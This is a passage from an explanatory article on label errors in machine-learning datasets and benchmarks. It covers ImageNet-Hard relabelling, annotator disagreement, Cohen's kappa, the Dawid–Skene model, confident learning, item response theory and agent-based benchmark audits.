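About half of ImageNet-Hard's pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could check them against the existing relabellings. To find the originals, Guo shrank each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and compared it with validation pictures of the same class. A match also required the full-sized pictures to have identical dimensions. This identified 5,646 pictures, of which 4,551 were unchanged copies and the rest were altered versions. Volkov and colleagues' annotators had reached a decision on 5,464 of them, and for 32% of those, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts was correct.

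The older labels support this finding. Beyer and colleagues' raters had accepted none of the proposed classes for 39% of the matched pictures, compared with 6% of the whole validation set. This evidence is less direct than the 32% figure because the raters judged only classes that models had proposed, but the filter had clearly collected pictures that people could not match to a class.

The other half, mostly sketches and everyday objects, had not been independently relabelled, so one volunteer judged 200 of these pictures without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 143 of them and judged 41% of their labels wrong. The volunteer had also missed 4 of 14 known errors in a control set, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 57%, with a range of 40% to 90%. For ImageNet-Hard as a whole, Guo estimates an error rate of 36% without the correction and 44% with it. Some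 of the apparent errors may be correct labels for objects that are impossible to recognise, especially in pictures from ObjectNet, where the label comes from how the photograph was taken.

Guo also tested whether AI models could do this checking. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each classified every label as right or wrong, and a picture was flagged as mislabelled only if both models classified its label as wrong. The table compares the results with human labels. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that were truly mislabelled, and recall is the share of mislabelled pictures that were flagged.

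| Pictures judged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet validation pictures | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Validation pictures that models fail | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| ImageNet-Hard, pictures from ImageNet | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-Hard, other sources | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The judges were right about most of the pictures they flagged in ImageNet-Hard, but they missed many errors. In the sample from its ImageNet half, they flagged 17% of the pictures, while 32% were mislabelled. On ImageNet-A, another benchmark of pictures that models had misclassified, they found only one of the 14 errors that the volunteer had found. A low number of flags from such judges is poor evidence that a dataset has few label errors.

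ImageNet-A is also the main exception to the general pattern. Among the labels the volunteer could judge, 10% were judged wrong, about the same as in ImageNet itself. After the filtering, people selected clear pictures of single objects, which may have removed many errors. However, the volunteer could not decide on 60 of the 200 pictures, so the true error rate could be considerably higher.

Guo tested 103 models. Among the five most accurate, 47% to 51% of each model's errors on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard were on pictures for which every accepted label was wrong. Developers who study those errors to find a model's weaknesses would spend about half their time on faulty items. But correcting the labels raised the best model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3% on the pictures that do contain an ImageNet class, because the model also lost points it had earned by matching wrong labels.

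The remedy is to check the items that remain after filtering. Guo took the 5,735 validation pictures that at least 50 classifiers had failed and kept the 444 that both relabellings confirmed as showing only the labelled class. Models that had played no part in the selection averaged 44% accuracy on these, compared with 22% on the full 5,735, so the verified set was still hard, though less than a tenth of the size.

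### Exams written to defeat current models

Expert exams often include only questions that leading models have failed. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used this filter. A good question with a wrong key passes it even when a model solves the question, because the model's correct answer doesn't match the key. When answers are free-form, a model is very unlikely to match a wrong number by luck, so nearly all such questions pass. As models improve, the filter removes more of the questions with correct keys, so wrong keys make up a larger share of those that remain.

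What remains is also harder to check than pictures are. Most people can see that a suspension bridge is not a pier, but a reviewer may need hours and the right expertise to find an error in a research-level answer. The scoring program can also reject a correct answer because it is written in a different but equivalent form. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates these false failures from real model errors and from faulty questions or answer keys. A filter that records only whether the model failed can't distinguish between them.

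Models' answers can help reviewers decide which labels to check. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve models in the study missed. One refers to a figure that is not in the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the answer in the key is to check the pulse first. When models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong, although models with similar training can also make the same mistake. No clinician reviewed the 107 questions, so the number of wrong keys among them is unknown.

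In a small test on several statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) went back to the original exam papers to check every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It confirmed two wrong answers in the keys, both for a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. The other questions were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models were not given.

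## Telling a wrong label from a disagreement

A reviewer who suspects a mistake in an exam's answer key can check the original paper. Most labels have no such original, so a reviewer who would have chosen a different label has only a second opinion. Whether the published label is wrong then depends on how clearly the dataset's definitions determine the correct one, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

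### Two views of disputed labels

On one view, most disputes over labels come from carelessness or gaps in the guidelines, and dataset creators can reduce both. Klie and colleagues recommend adding difficult cases to the guidelines rather than discarding items that annotators disagree on. They accept that some items, especially in language, have no single true label, but they argue that it is often much easier to decide whether a given label is wrong. Someone checking labels may be unsure whether a film review is neutral or mildly positive but still be certain that "very negative" is a mistake.

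In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) reject the idea that tasks that involve interpreting meaning have a single correct answer. They asked people to label the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence links gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to signs of the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". By definition, a cause must be sufficient to produce the disease, while a side effect need only be possible, but most experts could not tell from the sentence which one applied.

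Aroyo and Welty also found that more precise guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels. In a 2002 project called ACE, annotators had to assume that geographic relations never change. They therefore had to label the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" as placing her in the capital, which she had apparently just left. That label is correct by the dataset's rules, and annotators who follow them will agree on it, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know where people were.

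In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between annotators that have a plausible basis, such as an ambiguous item or several correct answers. She reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. In her view, a single answer makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?" The problem is larger in preference datasets, where people choose the better of two responses from a language model. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

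### Does disagreement go away?

If disagreement were only noise, a large group's ratings should cluster around one answer. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this with natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They asked 50 people to rate each pair of sentences on a sliding scale. After they removed unreliable raters and unusable pairs, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

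For each pair, they fitted one model with a single cluster of ratings and another that could have several, and tested both on ten ratings they had held back. Most pairs had a single cluster, but in 20% of them the second model found a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight. Extra clusters generally helped predict the held-back ratings, so the split was reproducible. One dispute was over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

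When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs, the ratings spread out more as the context grew. This is evidence against the explanation that raters disagreed because they imagined different contexts for the sentences. Some of the added spread may have come from fatigue, since paragraphs take more effort to read.

Supporters of detailed guidelines can reply that these raters disagreed because nobody had told them how to decide. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept the instructions light. They concede that strict rules might control the disagreement, but they wanted to record how people understand language without such rules. The two views differ partly over what a dataset is for. Someone sorting scanned documents can make a rule that cheques belong under "budget", and that rule makes the label right. But if a dataset is meant to record how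 people read a sentence, a rule that overrides their reading prevents it from doing so.

### Asking annotators to check themselves

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which of several competing labels are mistakes. Four annotators labeled 500 inference items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations without names and judged whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

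One item pairs the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral" because the text gives no maximum price, and both stood by this later. A third chose "contradiction" because the text mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5. That annotator later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether "contradiction" counts as an error therefore depends on whether the annotator who chose it or the other annotators decide.

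The error rate depends considerably on who judges the labels. The 500 items had received 878 labels, counting each label once per item. Of these, 129 (15%) failed when annotators checked their own labels, and 236 (27%) failed when a majority of the other annotators decided. The rates per item are higher, at 37.6% and 51.6%, apparently because they include cases where one annotator's explanation failed but another's passed for the same label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had picked items on which earlier annotators disagreed, so none of these rates is typical of ordinary datasets. After the self-check, items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so the procedure removed mistakes but not all the disagreement.

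In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data and separated four sources of variation: difficult items, annotators' lasting tendencies, momentary slips and differences in interpretation. When they defined an error as a departure from the consensus label, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. The odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items when they instead defined an error as a label the annotator later rejected. They derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations, which probably inflates the first figure. Still, an auditor who counts every departure from the consensus as an error will tend to find errors on ambiguous items, where annotators are most likely to stand by their labels.

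Chew and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a task has one shared truth. Annotators decide whether to accept each other's labels, and a statistical model estimates what those decisions depend on. If they depend mostly on the item, some items are hard and a single truth is a reasonable assumption. If they depend mostly on who is judging whom, the annotators probably interpret the task differently.

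### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time, especially if one label is much more common than the rest. Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

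Suppose two annotators sort 1,000 comments into "acceptable" and "toxic". Each calls 900 of them acceptable, and they agree on 900 comments. By chance they would both choose "acceptable" on $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the comments and "toxic" on $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is then $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82)$, or about 0.44. The raw agreement of 90% is much higher because most comments are easy "acceptable" cases. The annotators agree that 850 comments are acceptable and 50 are toxic, so each confirms only half of the 100 comments the other calls toxic. If both had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

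Researchers have no agreed threshold for an acceptable kappa. On one popular scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", but Klie and colleagues describe such boundaries as arbitrary. In about half of the cases they surveyed, the dataset's creators reported an agreement value without interpreting it. Some creators described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

If only one label can be right for each comment, disagreement gives a minimum number of errors, because at least one of the two annotators must be wrong each time. The annotators in the example disagree on 100 comments, so they have made at least 100 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 5%. Agreement doesn't give a maximum, because both annotators can make the same mistake. For example, if both mislabel the same 50 comments and make no other mistakes, kappa is 1 and 5% of the labels are wrong.

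Experts can also agree on a wrong label. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences states that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and haemophilic arthropathy, a joint disease. Medical experts labelled it as expressing that haemophilia causes the disease because they knew this to be true, but the sentence does not state it. Crowdworkers, who read more literally, marked no relation.

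Annotators who often disagree can still produce reliable labels if there are enough of them and their votes are combined well. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) concludes that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" to ensure a high-quality collection.

### Majority vote and the Dawid–Skene model

In Klie and colleagues' survey, 34% of the datasets that had to combine several people's labels used majority vote. This method gives every annotator the same weight, so two careless people can outvote a careful one.

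Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, offered an alternative. They were concerned with errors in patient records and wanted to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing the true answers. Their model gives every annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person chooses each label when a given label is true. It estimates these tables and the true labels together:

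1. Start with a rough guess, such as the majority labels or an assumed accuracy for each annotator.
2. Calculate how probable each label is for each item, given the votes and the current estimates of the annotators' reliability.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate every annotator's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates barely change, then give each item its most probable label.

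In step 2, the probability that the true label is $c$ is proportional to

$$\rho_c \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{c,k_j},$$

where $\rho_c$ is the overall share of items with label $c$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{c,k_j}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ gives the label they actually chose, $k_j$, if $c$ is true. Suppose "toxic" and "acceptable" are equally common, and the model has estimated that Ann is right 95% of the time and Ben and Cem 60% of the time. Ann votes "toxic" and the other two vote "acceptable". The majority label is "acceptable". The model compares $0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.152$ for "toxic" with $0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.018$ for "acceptable", which makes "toxic" about 89% probable.

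Klie and colleagues report that methods more elaborate than majority vote, such as the Dawid–Skene model, can produce better labels, although majority vote is often hard to beat. Only two papers in their survey used Dawid–Skene.

The model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently given the true label, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. This assumption fails if three of four annotators misread the guidelines in the same way. The model will then probably rate those three as reliable and the careful fourth as unreliable, and it may assign a high probability to the wrong label the three share.

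The model also assumes that every item has one true label. Suppose 50 annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 70%, split 30 to 20 between two equally common labels. The model would give the more popular label a probability above 99.9%, because under its assumptions ten extra votes are very strong evidence. If the split reflects two reasonable readings, as in a fifth of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs, that probability is wrong. A high probability from the model is therefore no evidence that the other label is an error.

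### Items that nobody can settle

An auditor may be unable to settle an item because two labels are equally defensible or because the information needed to choose is missing. Forcing a decision can hide the problem from later users. For example, the creators of a well-known mushroom dataset placed species of "unknown edibility" in the poisonous class. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) point out in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* that the dataset does not identify these species. Users therefore cannot tell from the dataset which mushrooms labelled "poisonous" are known to be poisonous.

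Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 labels and finds 860 right, 40 indefensible and 100 that reviewers cannot settle. For 35 of these 100, most reviewers would prefer a label other than the published one. The same audit can produce very different error rates:

| Treatment of the 100 unsettled items | Labels counted as wrong | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Let the reviewers' majority decide | 75 of 1,000 | 7.5% |
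| Accept every defensible label | 40 of 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Mark as uncertain and leave out | 40 of 900 | 4.4% |
| Mark as uncertain and report a range | 40 to 140 of 1,000 | 4% to 14% |

Accepting several labels suits items with more than one good answer, such as ImageNet pictures that show several objects. It follows Klie and colleagues' advice to ask whether an ambiguous item's label makes sense at all. But it also makes the test easier, since a model that guesses at random among three labels will be right two times in three if two of them count as correct. Reviewers who accept labels too readily will also excuse real errors.

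Marking items as uncertain is more appropriate when an answer exists but the reviewers cannot establish it. HLE-Verified, a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam, keeps such questions in a separate set. Leaving them out of the error rate assumes that their labels are wrong about as often as the rest. This is doubtful, because items that are hard for reviewers were probably hard for the original annotators too. Including them can leave a wide range of possible error rates. In Guo's sample of 200 ImageNet-A pictures, 60 were undecided, so the error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of those 60 labels are wrong.

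A third option is to publish how many people chose each label. For one of Aroyo and Welty's medical sentences, four votes went to "causes", three to "associated with" and four to "other". A single published label would hide that split. Plank urges dataset creators to release each annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data. The preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores but now includes the individual ones. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also propose scoring models by how well they predict the whole distribution of human answers.

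To calculate an error rate from published votes, somebody must decide how little support makes a label wrong. "Causes" has 36% of the votes on the medical sentence, so it counts as wrong if a label needs a majority and correct if it needs a fifth. Each item also needs enough votes to show a stable pattern. In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, that took at least 15 people per sentence, far more than the handful who label an item in most datasets.

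## Finding suspect labels by algorithm

Most teams can't afford to ask 15 people, or even one expert, about every item, so auditors often use a program to choose which labels people should check. Northcutt and colleagues report that in their study of ten test sets, this step often reduced the number of items needing a human check by as much as 90%. Some of these programs compare the labels with the predictions of a model trained on similar data. Others look for unusual patterns in many models' scores, or inspect a test's files much as a human reviewer would.

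### How confident learning works

Confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) is a method for finding labels to which a trained model assigns low probability. It needs only the labels and the model's predicted probability of every class for each item. The free software package cleanlab implements it.

The model used to check an item's label must not have trained on that item, because it could have memorised a wrong label. Auditors can ensure this by cross-validation. They split the data into, for example, five parts, train a model on four, use it to predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat until every item has a prediction. If a dataset has separate training and test sets, auditors can train a model on the training set and use it to check the test set directly.

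The method then has five steps:

1. For each class $j$, calculate a threshold $t_j$, which is the average probability the model gives to $j$ among the items labelled $j$.
2. Make a table of given labels against likely true labels. An item labelled $i$ goes into cell $(i,j)$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it reaches several thresholds, the class with the highest probability counts. If it reaches none, leave it out.
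3. Scale each row so that it adds up to the number of items with that label, and divide everything by the size of the dataset. The result is an estimated joint distribution, which gives the share of items with each combination of given and true label.
4. Add up the cells off the diagonal, where the two labels differ. This is the estimated error rate.
5. Rank the items by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the items with the lowest margins, as many as the estimated number of errors.

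If $C_{ij}$ is the count in a cell, $n_i$ the number of items labelled $i$ and $n$ the number of all items, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}, \qquad \hat\rho = 1-\sum_i \hat Q_{ii},$$

where $\hat Q_{ij}$ is the estimated share of items with given label $i$ and true label $j$, and $\hat\rho$ is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a dataset has ten pictures, five labelled "cat" and five labelled "frog", and a model gives them these probabilities:

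| Picture | Label | Probability of cat | Probability of frog | Counted as | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.05 | cat | 0.90 |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.10 | cat | 0.80 |
| 3 | cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | 0.60 |
| 4 | cat | 0.45 | 0.55 | left out | −0.10 |
| 5 | cat | 0.10 | 0.90 | frog | −0.80 |
| 6 | frog | 0.10 | 0.90 | frog | 0.80 |
| 7 | frog | 0.15 | 0.85 | frog | 0.70 |
| 8 | frog | 0.20 | 0.80 | frog | 0.60 |
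| 9 | frog | 0.25 | 0.75 | frog | 0.50 |
| 10 | frog | 0.80 | 0.20 | cat | −0.60 |

The threshold for "cat" is 0.64, the average of the first five cat probabilities, and the threshold for "frog" is 0.70, the average of the last five frog probabilities. Picture 5 has the label "cat" but easily reaches the frog threshold, and picture 10 is the reverse. Picture 4 reaches neither threshold.

The "cat" row of the count table therefore contains three likely cats and one likely frog, and the "frog" row contains one likely cat and four likely frogs. The "cat" row counts only four of the five pictures labeled "cat", so step 3 multiplies it by 5/4, which gives 3.75 and 1.25. Dividing by ten makes the two off-diagonal cells 12.5% and 10%, so the estimated error rate is 22.5%, or about two pictures. The method flags the two pictures with the lowest margins, 5 and 10.

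A simpler program would flag every item whose label differs from the class the model rates most probable, including picture 4. The class thresholds are meant to correct for a model that consistently assigns probabilities that are too high for one class and too low for another. The joint distribution also shows which classes people confuse. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang estimated that 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet were labelled "projectile", a broader class.

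### Errors that depend on the item

Confident learning assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class. A picture of a leopard may be more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but every picture of a leopard has the same chance of being labeled "jaguar". Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that under this assumption the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, provided the model's probabilities, which need not be perfect, meet certain conditions.

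People are more likely to mislabel a leopard half hidden by leaves than one in full view. The model is also more likely to be wrong about the hidden one, so its probabilities are least reliable where errors are most common. The algorithm also flags some unusual pictures whose labels are correct. Northcutt and colleagues found examples including a close-up of part of a sewing machine and an airplane seen from inside its cockpit.

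Crowdworkers checked the flagged items in the ten test sets and confirmed 51% of them as errors on average, ranging from 15% in MNIST to 90% in AudioSet, a collection of sound clips. The rule was lenient, counting a label as wrong if fewer than three of five workers supported it. In a collection of film reviews, 552 of the 725 confirmed errors had no majority for any answer, so some of them may reflect disagreement among the workers rather than wrong labels.

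Nobody checked the unflagged items in that study, so its 51% measures only precision. The confirmed errors in ImageNet's validation set came to 5.8% of the labels, about half the share that Volkov and colleagues later found by relabelling every picture. Different standards probably explain part of that gap. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flagged and those that people recognised.

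### A test on RVL-CDIP

Recall can be measured directly on the scanned pages of RVL-CDIP, because Larson and Leach had people review every label. In the test set of 40,000 pages, the reviewers found 4,317 label errors and could not settle another 402 labels, together 11.8% of the set. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the same pages, using cleanlab's default settings and probabilities from eleven kinds of model trained on the original training labels. They counted a flag as correct if the reviewers had found the label wrong or could not settle it.

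Depending on the model, confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%. It flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that reviewers had objected to, and 39.7% to 57.1% of its flags were correct. The table shows four of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Estimated error rate | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | 89.3% | 4.5% | 39.7% | 17.8% |
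| VGG-16 (image) | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| RoBERTa-base (text) | 92.5% | 4.8% | 51.2% | 22.1% |
| LayoutLMv3-base (image, text and layout) | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |

A flagged page was three to five times as likely to have a bad label as a page picked at random, so the flags were useful for finding errors. But the method failed as an estimate of how many errors there were. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, gave the lowest estimate. Its predictions differed from the published labels on only 5.2% of pages, so it must have predicted the published label on more than half of the pages where reviewers objected to that label.

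Confident learning missed many of the label errors in RVL-CDIP because the models had learned the dataset's mistakes. Unlike the random errors in Rolnick and colleagues' experiment, RVL-CDIP's errors mostly come from undefined category boundaries, and they follow the same pattern in both the training and test sets. If many memos in the training set are labeled "letter", a model learns to confidently classify such memos as letters. Reviewers objected to 30.7% of the "letter" labels in the test set, and confident learning caught 12.3% of those. It caught only 5.1% of the "email" labels that reviewers objected to.

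Two other explanations account for less of the failure. The first is that confident learning assumes every item has a true class on the list, and many of the disputed pages fit none of the 16 categories. But the method was only slightly better at finding the 1,166 labels for which reviewers had a correction. The second is that the reviewers' definitions are open to dispute, especially on the line between letters and memos. Leaving out the unsure labels would lower the reviewers' figure, but only to 10.8%.

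Other settings still missed most of the errors. Flagging every page where the model's prediction differed from the label caught more of them, between 23.5% and 38.4%, with about the same precision. Larson and Leach also ranked the pages by cleanlab's label quality score and took the worst 4,719, the same number as there were disputed labels. Only 34.5% to 40.0% of those pages had disputed labels.

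The number of flags was also a poor guide to the state of the dataset. When Larson and Leach repeated the procedure with corrected labels for both training and testing, it still flagged 0.9% to 3.8% of the pages, compared with 2.2% to 6.6% with the original labels. The ranges overlap, so a figure of 3% could have come from either version. Larson and Leach expect the same weakness in other methods that use a model trained on the labels to judge them, because they all assume that errors are rare.

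### Patterns in many models' marks

Many question-and-answer tests have no training set, but public leaderboards often store dozens of models' results on each question. An auditor can arrange these results in a response matrix, with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 wherever the model's answer matched the key. This method doesn't require training a model on the suspect labels.

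Models with higher total scores should usually do better on a sound question, but a wrong answer key can reverse this pattern. Suppose five models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% on a test. On one question, the three best models choose the right option and are marked wrong, while the two weakest choose the wrong option in the key and are marked right. The correlation between the marks on this question and the total scores is −0.87.

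Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into three signals:

- The item-total correlation is the one in the example, between the marks on one question and the total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation compares a question with each of the others. It treats each right or wrong mark as the visible result of a continuous quantity that did or did not cross a threshold, and estimates how closely those quantities are related.
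- The scalability coefficient adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with the variation expected by chance.

All three should be positive, or at least not negative, if a single ability determines how well a model does. Truong and colleagues derive this from the common practice of reporting one average score. If that score contains all the information the marks hold about a model's ability, the probability of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model, $\sigma(\theta_i - z_j)$, where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. A higher $\theta_i$ raises the chance of success on every question, so the questions cannot be negatively correlated except by chance.

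The argument weakens if a test measures several abilities. Truong and colleagues show that correlations stay positive as long as the abilities tend to go together and none of them makes a correct answer less likely. If either condition fails, a sound question may look faulty. For example, a few questions on Thai customs in a mathematics test could be easiest for models that are weak at mathematics.

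The team tested the signals on 997 questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems in which earlier human reviewers had found 88 invalid questions. All three signals found invalid questions faster than two simpler measures of how much the models disagreed. But the share of invalid questions fell quickly as reviewers moved down the list, and each signal missed some faults that another caught. The team then had experts inspect the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and found that up to 84% were invalid.

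A question can be invalid without having a wrong answer key. It may be ambiguous, or the marking program may reject "$4.00" because the key has "4". The Stanford AI Lab reports that in a separate check of 100 GSM8K questions, people judged about 30 invalid, all but two because of marking faults. OpenAI's o1 model had reviewed the same questions, given the key and several models' answers. The lab puts the model's precision at 98%. A single pass over 30 invalid questions cannot produce exactly that figure, so it may be an average of several runs.

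### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, describes how the chance of a correct answer to each question rises with ability. Its two-parameter form is $\sigma(a_i(\theta_m - b_i))$, where $\theta_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b_i$ the difficulty of item $i$, and $a_i$ how sharply the item separates weak from strong models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with two more parameters:

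$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big).$$

The left side is the probability that the model's answer matches the key. The floor $c_i$ is the probability for a very weak model, which may be guessing, and the ceiling $d_i$ is the probability for an arbitrarily strong one.

For a sound item, the ceiling $d$ should be close to 1. With $a=2$, $b=0$, $c=0.25$ and $d=1$, a model of ability −1 matches the key 34% of the time and a model of ability 1 matches it 91% of the time. With $d=0$ and the other values unchanged, the figures are 22% and 3%. A wrong key should produce the second curve, because stronger models increasingly choose another answer.

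Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from the items on which better models clearly did better. They then fitted each item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0, and subtracted the first fit's log-likelihood from the second's. A positive difference means the falling curve, with its ceiling at 0, fits the marks better. Leaving the ceiling free worked less well, partly because most estimates of it were close to 0 or 1 and hard to rank.

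They applied this to seven benchmarks with 20,986 items and 114 models. Three consist of factual multiple-choice questions. In the other four, a model picks the best of several responses to a request, and the label is the response the benchmark's creators preferred. One item asks for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, whose code reads like a play. The preferred response is in a different language, Brainfuck, while the rejected one uses the right syntax.

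Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label, not counting items where the choice was a matter of taste. Of all 874 items with a positive difference, 81% were either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the rest. This implies that the method caught a little over half of all such items, since 3% of about 18,000 unflagged items is roughly 550.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. It was also one of the 114 models on the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking. A more serious concern is that GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement with the answer key made the labels suspect. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors, but had sometimes judged a label correct when the choice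 was a matter of taste.

Ranking items by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the answer key is much simpler and worked almost as well, with a precision of 91.5% in the top 200. Counting disagreements from all models equally gave 73.5%, so most of the useful information comes from the strongest models. Using more models also raised precision in the top 100, from 71% with seven models to 90% with 29 and 98% with all 114.

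A hard question with a correct key can produce the same falling curve as a question with a wrong key. This happens if weak models guess at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel suspect this in six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. However, they assumed that all of the test's keys were right because experts had validated them, so some of the six may be real errors.

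### Agents that inspect the whole task

Marks can show that something is wrong with an item but not what it is. Many newer benchmarks also have no simple answer key. Instead, a model carries out a task on a computer, and a test program checks whether it succeeded. To review such an item, a person has to compare the instructions with the test program, and both with the software the model could use.

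Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave this work to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps. In their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads the benchmark and lists each task's files, including the instructions, reference solution, environment and tests, in a standard format. A second agent inspects the files with ordinary command-line tools and records any faults.

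Each fault falls into one of three groups. The instructions may omit something the tests require, such as how to sort records. The environment may lack a program that the instructions require. Or the evaluation may be unfair, for example because the reference answer is wrong or the test rejects valid solutions. The agent also rates the severity of each fault, where a major fault is one that makes the task unsolvable. It then cites the file that supports its claim and suggests a repair.

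In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads the test results and records of other agents' earlier attempts, which may reveal faults that appear only when the task runs.

Wang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to run the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. These figures were taken before any human check. They include unclear instructions and missing software, which made up most of the faults in some fields, so they are not label error rates.

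Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of the 56 major findings they checked, and at least partly agreed with 91%. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so precision could differ on the others. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings from trajectory mode on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Records of real attempts probably help the agent rule out imagined faults, but the sample is small and comes from a single benchmark.

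To estimate recall, Wang and colleagues compared the audit's findings with faults others had already found. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently repaired 21 faults of the relevant kind. The audit, which used the older Claude Opus 4.6 here, clearly identified 14 of them and partly identified three more. It also clearly identified 15 of 24 known faults in one scientific benchmark and 10 of 12 in another. Recall for all faults may be lower, because lists of known faults omit those that people also find hard to notice.

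The agent's results also depend on what it reads. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both ways, the static audit flagged on average only 53% of the major faults that the trajectory audit found. Some problems, such as ambiguous metadata, were mainly visible in the static audit, so a task that passes one kind of audit may fail the other.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Input | Precision | Recall | Main blind spot |
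|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Labels and one model's class probabilities | 51% on average in ten test sets; 40–57% on RVL-CDIP | 10.5–22.8% on RVL-CDIP | Mistakes the model learned from the labels |
| Correlation signals | Marks of many models | Up to 84% of the top 50 | Incomplete on GSM8K for every signal | Tests of several separate abilities |
| Item response theory | Marks of many models | 95% of the top 200 | A little over half, as judged by GPT-5.4 | Wrong keys that strong models agree with |
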